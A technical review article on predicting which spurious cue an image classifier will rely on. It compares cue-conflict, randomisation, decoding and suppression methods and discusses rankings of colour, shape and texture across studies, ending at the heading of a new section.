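# Predicting which spurious cue a neural network will adopt

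## The prediction problem and how reliance on a cue is measured

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match the labels people have given to a set of example inputs. More than one property of the inputs may be able to produce this match. When several properties predict the label, a network usually comes to rely on some and neglect the rest, and its behaviour on new inputs depends on which ones it relies on. Since about 2020, some researchers have tried to predict which properties a network will rely on.

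Suppose that in a training set of coloured objects, every red object is a circle labelled A and every blue object is a square labelled B. The rules "red means A" and "circle means A" both fit every example. Both also reach 100% on ordinary test accuracy, which researchers compute on fresh images from the same source. The two rules give different answers only for blue circles and red squares, and that source contains neither. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term underspecification for this situation, in which a network could learn any of several equally plausible properties.

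A *cue* is a property of the input that helps to predict the label; most papers call it a "feature". The *core cue* is the one that the designers want the network to use. If they want it to sort objects by outline, shape is the core cue and colour is a *spurious cue*, meaning that it predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. "Shortcut" means nearly the same. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that authors tend to use "spurious" for cues that enter through a badly built dataset and "shortcut" for cues that a network picks up easily. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that the field has no agreed formal definition and proposes a comparative one: a cue is a shortcut only relative to another cue, and the evidence comes from examples where the two conflict. A *proxy* is whatever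 a trained system responds to or pursues instead of what its designers intended. If the network in the example sorts by colour, colour is its proxy.

*Predictivity* is how often a cue, used alone, gives the right training label. Both cues in the small example have a predictivity of 100%, but in real data cues usually differ. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of separating white swans from bears, where a classifier that uses colour gets polar bears wrong and one that uses shape hardly makes any mistakes. *Reliance* is how far a trained network's outputs change when a cue changes. Predictivity can be calculated from the dataset before training, but it doesn't determine how much the trained network will rely on the cue.

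The prediction problem is to determine, before any test, which cue a network will follow, given its training data, architecture and training procedure. A network *follows* a cue on an input when it outputs the label that the cue indicates. The random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, may be unknown. If the cue a network follows varied with the seed, the best possible prediction without knowing the seed would be a probability.

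### Three grades of prediction

Claims to have solved the problem vary considerably in scope. The least ambitious rank named cues in a fixed order, such as "colour before shape". *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports such an order for images of simple objects, with colour at the top. Anyone can apply a fixed order, and a single well-made experiment can refute it. But it covers only the cues it lists, so an order of colour, then size, then shape can't be used to predict whether a network will rely on a watermark.

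A score measured for each cue applies more widely, because it can also be measured for new cues. The researcher scores every candidate and predicts that the network will adopt the cue with the best score. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each cue from the activations of an untrained network with random weights, and suggested this as "a cheap way to predict" which cues the network might use. Hermann and colleagues instead use *availability*, meaning how easily a given network can extract and use a cue, apart from its predictivity. To measure a score, though, somebody must first collect examples labeled for each candidate cue.

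The most demanding kind of prediction gives a numerical threshold at which the network switches from one cue to another. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as data compression. On their theory, a network trained on more and more examples moves from a simple spurious cue to a complex one, but only when the complex rule shortens the description of the labels by more bits than it takes to describe the rule itself. The error in such a prediction can be measured. If the theory predicted a switch at 2,000 examples and it happened at 10,000, the prediction would be right about the order of the two cues but off by a factor of five on the number of examples.

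A reliable prediction of which cue a network will adopt would help evaluators, the people who check a trained system before others use it, decide what to test first. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, for example, might rely on proxies such as the make of the scanner, the patient's age or posture, the sharpness of the image, or a mark the hospital leaves on the film. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens. Testing twenty candidate proxies against the core cue takes twenty tests, and testing every pair of candidates against each other takes another 190. Each test needs images in which the two cues disagree, and such images may be expensive or may not exist. A bad prediction does harm because the evaluator spends the budget on cues the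 network ignores and is falsely reassured by the clean results.

### Cue-conflict tests

The simplest and most direct way to measure cue choice is a cue-conflict test, in which the researcher presents inputs whose two cues point to different labels and records which label the network gives. For the coloured objects, these inputs are blue circles and red squares. A network might label every ordinary image correctly but, on 100 conflicting images (50 of each kind), give the colour's label 90 times and the shape's label 10 times. Its colour share is then 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.9.

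Scimeca and colleagues extend the idea to more than two cues. They build what they call a diagonal training set, in which several cues always vary together, and then test on the combinations that training left out. In their illustration colour, shape and size each have three values that go with the labels 1, 2 and 3. A small blue triangle then separates all three cues at once, because its size points to label 1, its shape to label 2 and its colour to label 3. To summarise many such tests they compute an *unbiased accuracy* for each cue: they label every possible combination by that cue alone and count how often the network agrees. With $K$ cues of $L$ values each there are $L^K$ combinations. Write $v$ for one of them, $v_k$ for the label to which cue $k$ points in it, and $x_v$ for an image that shows it. The unbiased accuracy of a network $f$ for cue $k$ is then

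$$A_k=L^{-K}\sum_{v}P\big(f(x_v)=v_k\big),$$

the average rate at which the network agrees with cue $k$ when every combination counts equally. The small example has four combinations. On the two that occur in training, the network is always right by either labelling. On the two conflicting ones it agrees with colour 90% of the time and with shape 10% of the time. Its unbiased accuracy is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95 for colour and (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.55 for shape. Scimeca and colleagues prove that a score of 1 for one cue means that the network always follows that cue, and that every other cue must then score exactly $1/L$, here 0.5. So 0.55 for shape is close to the floor, whatever it may look like at first sight.

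The same arithmetic can reveal that a cue is missing from the list. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks reached 100% accuracy on test images where the three cues agreed, but none of the three unbiased accuracies was high enough to account for that result. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had found another cue that nobody had labelled. This is awkward for an evaluator because a conflict test can only compare cues that somebody has thought of.

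In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found most of the other difficulties in the best-known test of this type. Geirhos and colleagues built that test in 2019, using a style-transfer program to make images that combine the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another. The usual score is the shape bias, $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The formula leaves out answers that match neither, so a network that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%, although the first barely responds to either cue. Shape bias can also rise only because the network has become worse at identifying texture.

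Answers that match neither cue are common in that test. For convolutional networks (the standard type for images) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Kim and colleagues report an average accuracy of 4% for shape and 21% for texture when all of the networks' labels are allowed. Restricting the answers to the benchmark's own short list of classes raises the figures to 20% and 30%. The shape bias computed from these averages rises from 0.16 to 0.40 with no change to any network, so the result depends partly on how the test is scored.

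The images are also a problem, because a fair comparison needs two cues of about equal strength and style transfer gives no control over their relative strength. In one image, the texture of an elephant hides the outline of a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement among them was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The coloured circles and squares avoid this problem because red and blue are easy to tell apart, but few cues of practical interest are so distinct.

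### Randomising one cue

Conflict tests set cues against each other. One can instead break the link between a single cue and the label, and see how much accuracy falls. Shah and colleagues give the exact definition. Let $D$ be the distribution from which examples $(x,y)$ come, with $x$ the input and $y$ the label, and let $S$ be the part of the input that carries the cue. Draw an example from $D$, then overwrite $S$ with the corresponding part of another, independently drawn example. The rest of the input and the label stay as they were. Call the distribution of these altered examples $D_S$. The *S-randomised accuracy* of a classifier $f$ is the share of them that it gets right:

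$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_S}\left[f(x)=y\right].$$

For the network that follows colour in 90 of 100 conflicts, suppose red and blue are equally common. Overwriting the colour leaves half the images as they were, since the new colour happens to equal the old one, and on these the network is always right. The other half become conflicting images whose label still goes with the shape. There the network is right only 10% of the time. Its colour-randomised accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, a fall of 45 points from 100%. Overwriting the shape instead gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, a fall of five points. The same calculation works for other networks:

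| Conflicts in which the network follows colour | Accuracy with colour randomised | Accuracy with shape randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 55% | 95% |
| 50 of 100 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 of 100 | 100% | 50% |

When there are two cues and both predict the label perfectly, randomising a cue gives the same information as the conflict test. (The figures 0.55 and 0.95 are the unbiased accuracies again, with the cues exchanged.) With three cues, randomising one at a time can fail to detect reliance. Suppose a network outputs the majority vote of colour, shape and size, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Randomising any one cue leaves the other two in agreement, so accuracy stays at 100% in all three tests, and a careless reader would conclude that the network uses none of the cues.

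Shah and colleagues guard against this by measuring in both directions. They randomise the cue $S$, and separately they randomise everything except $S$. They conclude that a two-class network relies on $S$ alone only if accuracy drops to 50% when $S$ is randomised and does not change when everything else is. They found this for the simplest cue in several artificial datasets. For the majority network, randomising shape and size together while leaving colour intact lowers accuracy to 50%. Both altered cues come from the same second example, so they always agree and outvote colour, and half the time they indicate the wrong label. Randomising either of them alone had not lowered accuracy, and this contrast shows that the network relies on more than one cue. Shah and colleagues also compare the network's raw scores before and after randomisation, because a cue can shift those scores without changing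 the predicted label, and therefore without affecting accuracy.

Neither measure shows how much reliance on a spurious cue is too much. When the core cue is imperfect, the statistically best classifier may give some weight to a correlated spurious cue, so Hermann and colleagues measure bias by subtracting an optimal classifier's reliance from the model's.

No separate set of numbers in a photograph encodes texture alone, so researchers blur or scramble the image instead. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, defend this method, which they call suppression, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue in an artificial conflict yet depend on a different one in ordinary images. Their suppression tests reversed the conflict test's finding of a texture bias. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance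 with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, then objected that a fall in accuracy reflects both the network's reliance on the cue and the damage that the alteration does to the image. Some blurs destroy more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog than some distortions do. They estimated this damage by how much each alteration reduced the separation between categories in a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. When they compared blurring with distortion at equal damage, the result reversed again. The matching may not be the only cause, since they also replaced the earlier study's way of disrupting shape, which cuts the image into patches and shuffles or rotates them, with a smoother distortion. Still, their objection applies to any comparison between two cues that require different alterations.

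Removing a cue entirely can also give a misleading measure of reliance. Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. In one test they painted the top half black to see what the network would predict from the bottom half alone. They point out that the black area may itself act as a cue, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black area looks more like a 1.

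### Decoding, and the difference between representing a cue and using it

The third method examines a network's activations, the numbers each layer produces for a given input. Hermann and Lampinen freeze a trained network, record one layer's activations for many images, and train a separate linear classifier, often called a probe, to predict a cue such as shape from them. The probe's accuracy is the cue's *linear decodability*. A practical advantage of this method is that it doesn't require images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The probe does need examples in which the cues vary independently, because otherwise it could predict shape from colour information.

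High decodability shows that the network represents the cue, but not that it uses it. In a typical classifier, the last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the products to get a score for each label. Suppose one activation is high for circles and low for squares, and its weight is zero. A probe can read the shape perfectly from that activation, yet the shape can't affect the output through it. The network that followed colour in 90 of 100 conflicts might have a shape decodability of 60% or 100%, and neither figure can be worked out from the other.

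Kirichenko and colleagues showed that something close to this happens in real networks. Their two-part images resemble the coloured circles and squares, because in one version of the training set the top and bottom halves always agreed. They counted the bottom half as the core cue and measured accuracy on the worst of the four possible combinations of halves. The network relied on the top digit and scored 0% on that group. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's last internal activations, using a small balanced set of images in which the halves varied independently. When the bottom half held a 7 or a 9, this classifier reached 99% on the worst group, so the activations already contained the information needed to classify the bottom half.

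A control experiment limits what this result shows. Kirichenko and colleagues applied the same linear classifier to networks trained on the top half alone, which had never seen the harder pictures in the bottom half. Its accuracy was 92.5% when the bottom half held digits, 92.1% when it held clothing and 61.4% when it held cars and trucks. Much of what a probe decodes may therefore come from general-purpose image features that the network would have learned anyway. When the halves always agreed in training, decoding accuracy was clearly above the control only for digits. Once they disagreed in as few as 1% of training images, it was above the control on all three datasets.

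The gap is just as wide in language. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. A probe could still read tense from the networks' activations. On the simplest network, the probe was 82.2% accurate, compared with 82.4% when the network was trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense text and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which are lists of numbers for individual words, learned earlier from other text. In a further comparison, using random starting vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from about 84% to 60%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, describes such cases as leftovers, meaning information from earlier processing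 that no later computation uses.

Failure to decode a cue is more informative, up to a point. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a network cannot use a property that its activations do not contain, so extractability is necessary for use but not sufficient. This argument applies to extraction by any method, however, and a linear probe can miss a cue that is present if the network packs many cues into overlapping directions of the same activations, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes.

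Showing that a network uses a property, rather than just represents it, requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises, researchers find the directions in the activations from which a linear classifier, or probe, can read a property. They delete these directions one after another and check whether the network's behaviour changes. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the size of that change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a finer-grained version of the experiment that splits the activations into many small components. The components that a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that most affected the network's output. Deleting components important for both the probe and the output flipped the output far more often than deleting an equal number important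 only for the probe, which changed the probe's reading but not the network's behaviour.

In early evidence for a score that predicts cue choice, Hermann and Lampinen report that networks prefer the cue that was most decodable before training. But in their image experiments they measured that preference by decoding too, finding that a probe could read one cue better than the other after training. They tested use directly only in a separate experiment with strings of ones and zeros, where they made one cue unpredictive and measured how well the network did with the other. In that experiment, the hard cue was reliably decodable only when the network was using it, while the easy cue remained fairly decodable even when it didn't help with the task.

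## Rankings of colour, shape, texture and other visual cues

Researchers have ranked visual cues in two ways. Some train a network on artificial images in which several cues predict the label equally well, and see which cue it adopts. Others take networks already trained on photographs and test them on altered images. The two methods give different rankings, and researchers who use the second also disagree about the order.

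### The Trifeature images

The best-known ranking from artificial images is colour, then shape, then texture. It comes from Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature dataset, in which each image shows one object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. The object fits in a 128 × 128 pixel square, which they rotated by up to 45 degrees either way and placed at random in a 224 × 224 pixel image. They rotated the texture separately and made it fine enough to recognise within 10 × 10 pixels. They drew 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations. From these 100,000 images, they could pick training sets in which any two cues were correlated as strongly as they chose.

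The main test used training sets in which two cues matched perfectly. In one set of 4,900 images, every shape had its own colour, so either cue gave the label, while texture varied freely. In another, shape and texture matched and colour varied. Two convolutional networks, the early AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50, were trained on these sets. Linear probes then measured how well each cue could be read from the trained networks. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, because each cue had seven values.

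After training on the first set, which paired colour with shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. After training on the second, which paired shape with texture, shape was much easier to decode than texture. ResNet-50 gave the same order in both cases, according to the supplement to Hermann and Lampinen's paper. Training on the first set also made shape harder to decode than it had been before training in two of the three AlexNet layers they probed, even though shape predicted every label correctly. The ranking of colour, then shape, then texture combines these two comparisons. Hermann and Lampinen didn't pair colour with texture, so colour's lead over texture is an inference.

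One proposed predictor is how well each cue can be decoded from the untrained network. Random weights still turn different inputs into different activations, so a probe can often read a cue from them. Before training, colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Shape came second and texture third in both networks and in every AlexNet layer probed, the same order as after training.

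That agreement is limited evidence, because the predictor was tested on only two pairs of cues, and guessing would get both right one time in four. The second network adds only a little, since it was trained on the same images. Both pairs may also have been easy to rank. Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, would have been a harder test. The large letter counts as shape and the small one as texture. Both could be decoded with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, where guessing gives 4.3%, and with about 25% accuracy from an untrained ResNet-50. Hermann and Lampinen didn't train networks on Navon figures in which the two letters predicted the label equally well, so there is no record of what happens when two cues are almost equally decodable. The difference in accuracy between AlexNet and ResNet-50 also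 shows that a decoding score depends on the network as well as the cue, so scores can be used to rank cues within one network but not to compare cues across networks.

In further training sets, one cue always gave the right label and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1, which means no correlation, and 0.9. Training made the second cue slightly more decodable than in the untrained network only when the probability was 0.9. At lower probabilities, the cue stayed as decodable or became less so, and the decrease was about the same at almost every probability. On these images, an imperfect cue therefore gained little until it was nearly as predictive as the perfect one. In the binary-input experiment, however, an easy cue beat a somewhat more predictive hard one.

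The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of Hermann and Lampinen's paper, which summarises the referees' opinions, calls the work good but lists two concerns that the paper leaves open. The first is that the paper does not control for the difficulty of the cues. The ten colours may be easier to tell apart than the ten shapes. Ten neighbouring shades of green, on objects that were either circles or crosses, might well have reversed the ranking. Random placement and rotation also change which pixels a shape occupies, while a red object is red wherever it lies. The second concern is whether the results carry over to natural images such as those in ImageNet.

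### Four cues at once, and the space of solutions

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the comparison with more cues and different networks and images. They used dSprites, a public dataset of small white figures in three shapes, six sizes and 40 orientations on a black background, and added red, green and blue versions. Their diagonal training set used three values each of colour, size, shape and orientation. They trained a plain feedforward network with five hidden layers, a convolutional ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes how relevant each patch is to the others.

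Colour ranked first in all three networks, with an unbiased accuracy near 100%. The feedforward network and the transformer followed colour almost exclusively, and their accuracy on the other cues was about 33%, which is chance level for three labels. ResNet20 also responded to size, shape and orientation, in that order. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the set of predictive cues, size ranked first and the rest kept their order. They ran each experiment ten times from different initial weights and saw little variation in most cases, so for these drawings a forecaster can do almost as well without knowing the seed.

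On the photographs of faces, where each cue had two values, ethnicity ranked first, gender second and age third in all three kinds of network, but no cue dominated as colour had in the drawings. Scimeca and colleagues interpret ethnicity's top rank as a preference for skin colour, consistent with the result for the drawings. That is plausible, but the ethnicity labels also correlate with other visible differences, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of skin colour.

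One explanation for the order is based on the space of possible weights. This space has one dimension per weight, so every setting of a network's weights is a point in it. The settings that fit the training set are called solutions. Some solutions classify by colour and others by shape. No solution can follow both cues everywhere, because the cues disagree on the combinations left out of training. If colour solutions fill far more of the space than shape solutions, training is more likely to end at a colour solution.

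The volume of such a region is hard to measure, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it indirectly for ResNet20:

1. They trained the network on all combinations, labelled by one cue alone, which forced it to follow that cue.
2. They shifted its weights by a random step of a chosen length.
3. They retrained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and checked whether it still followed the same cue.

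The size of a cue's basin of attraction is the longest step from which the network returns to that cue. A network that followed colour returned to colour even after long steps. Networks that followed shape, size or orientation switched to colour as the steps got longer. Colour had the largest basin, followed by shape, size and orientation. The order of preference was the same except that size came before shape, so predicting preference from the basins would have got that pair wrong.

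The curvature of the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) around each solution is a worse predictor. On the drawings, colour solutions lay in flat regions and orientation solutions in sharp valleys, which fits the explanation. But on the faces, the loss was steepest around the gender solutions, even though the networks preferred gender to age.

What makes colour solutions plentiful, on this account, is that the rule for colour is simple. Scimeca and colleagues borrow a result about random weights, which bounds the probability $P(f)$ that they produce a function $f$:

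$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

Here $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants. Each additional $1/a$ bits of program length halves the bound, so complicated functions must be rare. $K(f)$ can't be computed exactly, so the stand-in was the size of the smallest ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough to fully learn orientation. This order matches the preferences exactly, including the pair that the basin comparison put in the wrong order.

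Forecasting with this procedure requires labelled images of every combination of cues and a separate series of trained networks for each cue. Anyone who has those images can run the conflict test directly instead. The weight counts also depend on how the cues were drawn. Four saturated colours on black need very little computation to separate. Orientation was divided into ranges of angles, and a triangle and an ellipse in the same range look quite different.

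### Texture before shape in networks trained on photographs

On ImageNet photographs, the order of shape and texture appears to reverse. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures, producing 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to four convolutional networks that had classified all the original pictures correctly. When people named one of the two categories in an image, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' figures were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

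The same two designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, preferred shape to texture on the Trifeature images, so architecture alone can't account for the reversal. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained both designs to classify images with conflicting shape and texture by one cue or the other. Across three datasets, the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. Navon figures give the fairest comparison because their large and small letters differ only in scale. On these figures, AlexNet needed less data and less time to learn shape than texture.

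Part of the difference may arise because Hermann and Lampinen ranked cues by how well they could be decoded from a network, while Geirhos and colleagues ranked them by the network's answers. These measures can disagree even within a single network. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith could extract more shape information from the later layers of an ImageNet network than was reflected in its answers. Hermann and Lampinen cite that work for the finding that shape is more decodable than texture in the convolutional layers of such a network, so decoding ranks shape first on ImageNet too. A cue-conflict test on networks trained with the Trifeature pairs would show whether their preference for shape extends to their answers.

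The training data account for another part. The Trifeature cues were equally predictive by construction, but ImageNet was not designed that way. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects. Such a network still included the correct ImageNet label in its top five predictions 70.0% of the time. They then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes most of the link between texture and label, and the same design reached only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs followed shape in 81% of its decisive answers to the conflict images, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. This suggests that networks trained on ImageNet follow texture partly because it predicts the labels well, and that they mostly follow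 shape when it no longer does.

How the training photographs are cropped also matters. Networks are usually trained on random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, and a small crop may cut an object's outline while leaving its surface intact. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that using centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5% to 28.4%. They also pretrained networks without ImageNet's labels, on tasks such as recognising how far a picture had been rotated, and added a classifier afterwards. These networks still classified by texture most of the time, so the labels can't be the whole cause. Their AlexNet classified by shape in 28.2% of cases, against 42.9% for the AlexNet of Geirhos and colleagues, so such figures clearly vary between copies of one design or with details of the scoring.

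### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute that ImageNet networks prefer texture at all, arguing that the conflict images favour it. Style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so texture fills more of the picture than shape does, and the transferred "texture" still includes colours and pieces of contour. The human results may also overstate the preference for shape, since participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines.

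Their own experiment leaves the cues in agreement and weakens them one at a time. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and made four altered versions of each. Cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall outline, which they call global shape. Using a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object, or local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges weakens texture, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures, for people and eight of the twelve networks.

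| | 3 × 3 shuffle (global shape) | 6 × 6 shuffle (local shape) | Smoothing (texture) | Grey (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
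| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle does by far the most damage to every network, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Removing local shape hurt a ResNet-50 more than removing texture did in 88.0% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions include corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which people would also describe by their surfaces.

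But the first and third columns are closer to the older finding than the conclusion suggests. Eleven of the twelve networks lost more accuracy when the texture was smoothed than when the 3 × 3 grid was shuffled. EfficientNet lost more from the shuffle, and people lost slightly more from it. Most of these gaps are small, and large pieces preserve much of the outline. Still, if "shape" means the overall outline, the networks relied more on texture and people more on shape, as Geirhos and colleagues found. The new result concerns contours at an intermediate scale, roughly the size of a 37-pixel square, which the conflict test did not treat as a separate category. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the supposed texture preference may have been reliance on local shape.

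The alterations also differ in strength. When Burgert and colleagues checked them with standard image measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, so as a control the team drew the edges of the shuffled pieces onto intact pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on the pictures with added edges and 6.9% on the shuffled ones. The team is right that the edges don't explain the whole drop in score, but they account for around half of it.

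Jiang and colleagues designed their comparison at equal damage to remove this imbalance. They describe each picture by a fixed set of wavelet measurements, which record how much fine and coarse detail each region contains, and project these into a space that separates the 16 categories as well as possible. In that space they compute $J$, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. The damage from an alteration is

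$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. It is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before and 0.5 if half of their separation is gone. At similar values of this index, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blurring than under distortion, which puts texture ahead of shape again.

The index treats the two cues fairly only if the wavelet measurements detect damage to shape as well as they detect damage to texture. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the space to the same 800 pictures on which they computed $J_{\text{clean}}$, keeping up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so few pictures, part of the original separation probably comes from chance features of individual pictures, which almost any alteration would disturb. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar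 trends, but they all depend on hand-designed measurements, whether or not they use the same fitted space.

Kim and colleagues avoid both conflict and suppression by showing shape and texture in separate pictures. Their benchmark has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They score a network by averaging 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label, so a right label in fourth place counts 0.25. Human agreement on these pictures is 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, far higher than on the style-transfer images. Convolutional networks put the right label first for 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. This 17-point gap is the same as on the style-transfer images, where they scored 4% for shape and 21% for texture. But the networks recognise both cues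 far more often in the new pictures, so the ratio of texture to shape falls from about 5 to about 1.4. Some of the gap may come from the categories, because clocks may be harder to recognise than strawberries.

On balance, the evidence suggests that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on global outline, though it is less one-sided than the first reports implied. The ranking of local shape depends on how researchers disrupt it.

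### Vision transformers and vision-language models

ViT, DeiT and Swin in the table are vision transformers. The version of CLIP tested here is a transformer trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. All four models keep between 64% and 76% of their accuracy when local shape is removed, and CLIP is within about three points of the human score in every column. Burgert and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from captions leads models to use cues more as people do.

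Architecture explains less of this than the grouping suggests. The basic and the modern ResNet-50 have the same design, and the modern training recipe alone raised the score from 27.6% to 61.8%, nearly level with ViT. Many modern recipes include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, the four networks trained without CutMix kept 22% to 42% of their accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, and the eight trained with it kept 44% to 76%. The twelve networks differ in many other respects, so this comparison can't establish that CutMix caused the difference. But training on pictures with pasted rectangles may be enough to make a network better at classifying shuffled ones, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some training methods resemble their tests.

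The advantage of transformers doesn't depend entirely on cutting pictures up. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blurring and smooth distortion. This makes them more robust to the loss of either cue, but doesn't show that they rank the cues differently. When Scimeca and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on the coloured dSprites figures, with four equally predictive cues, it relied on colour as exclusively as the plain feedforward network did.

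### Whether the order belongs to the cues

Colour is the clearest test of whether a named cue keeps the same rank in general. It came first on both sets of drawings and in five network designs, but it comes last in networks trained on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised grey pictures of objects as well as coloured ones. In the experiments of Burgert and colleagues, the basic ResNet-50 lost less than 8% of its accuracy on grey pictures. When they suppressed both shape and texture, leaving only colour, networks fine-tuned on everyday photographs lost almost all their accuracy.

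The simplest explanation is predictivity, or how reliably a cue indicates the label. On the drawings, colour always indicated the label, whereas cars and cups come in many colours. Burgert and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation by training the same network, ResNet-50, with the same basic method on five sets of medical images and five of aerial and satellite images. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical sets, which include skin lesions and stained tissue, but not on a set of chest X-rays that had no colour to remove. On the aerial images, where fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface pattern, networks depended heavily on texture and also on colour, and less on local shape than networks for everyday photographs did. A ranking of cues based on one of these three kinds of image would therefore have misled an evaluator working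 with either of the others.

"Colour before shape" can therefore hold only for cues that are about equally predictive. Even then, the evidence comes from two palettes of distinct colours. Neither Hermann and Lampinen nor Scimeca and colleagues made the colours more alike while keeping the shapes fixed, which would directly test whether the order can reverse. The face photographs are the only natural images here with equally predictive cues, and the networks' preferences were much weaker on them.

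Studies also use the same cue names for different things. Texture is a fine pattern filling a single object in the Trifeature images, but a small letter with its own outline in a Navon figure. Geirhos and colleagues count as texture any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture crowded with bottles has a bottle texture that includes the bottles' shapes. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, and assign contours at the scale of an object's parts to shape. Under these definitions, the same patch of folded elephant skin could count as either texture or shape. A fixed ranking of cue names can't be used to predict which cue a network will follow on new images without measuring how well each cue predicts the label in those images and how easily the network can extract it.

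## Simple rules preferred to complex ones

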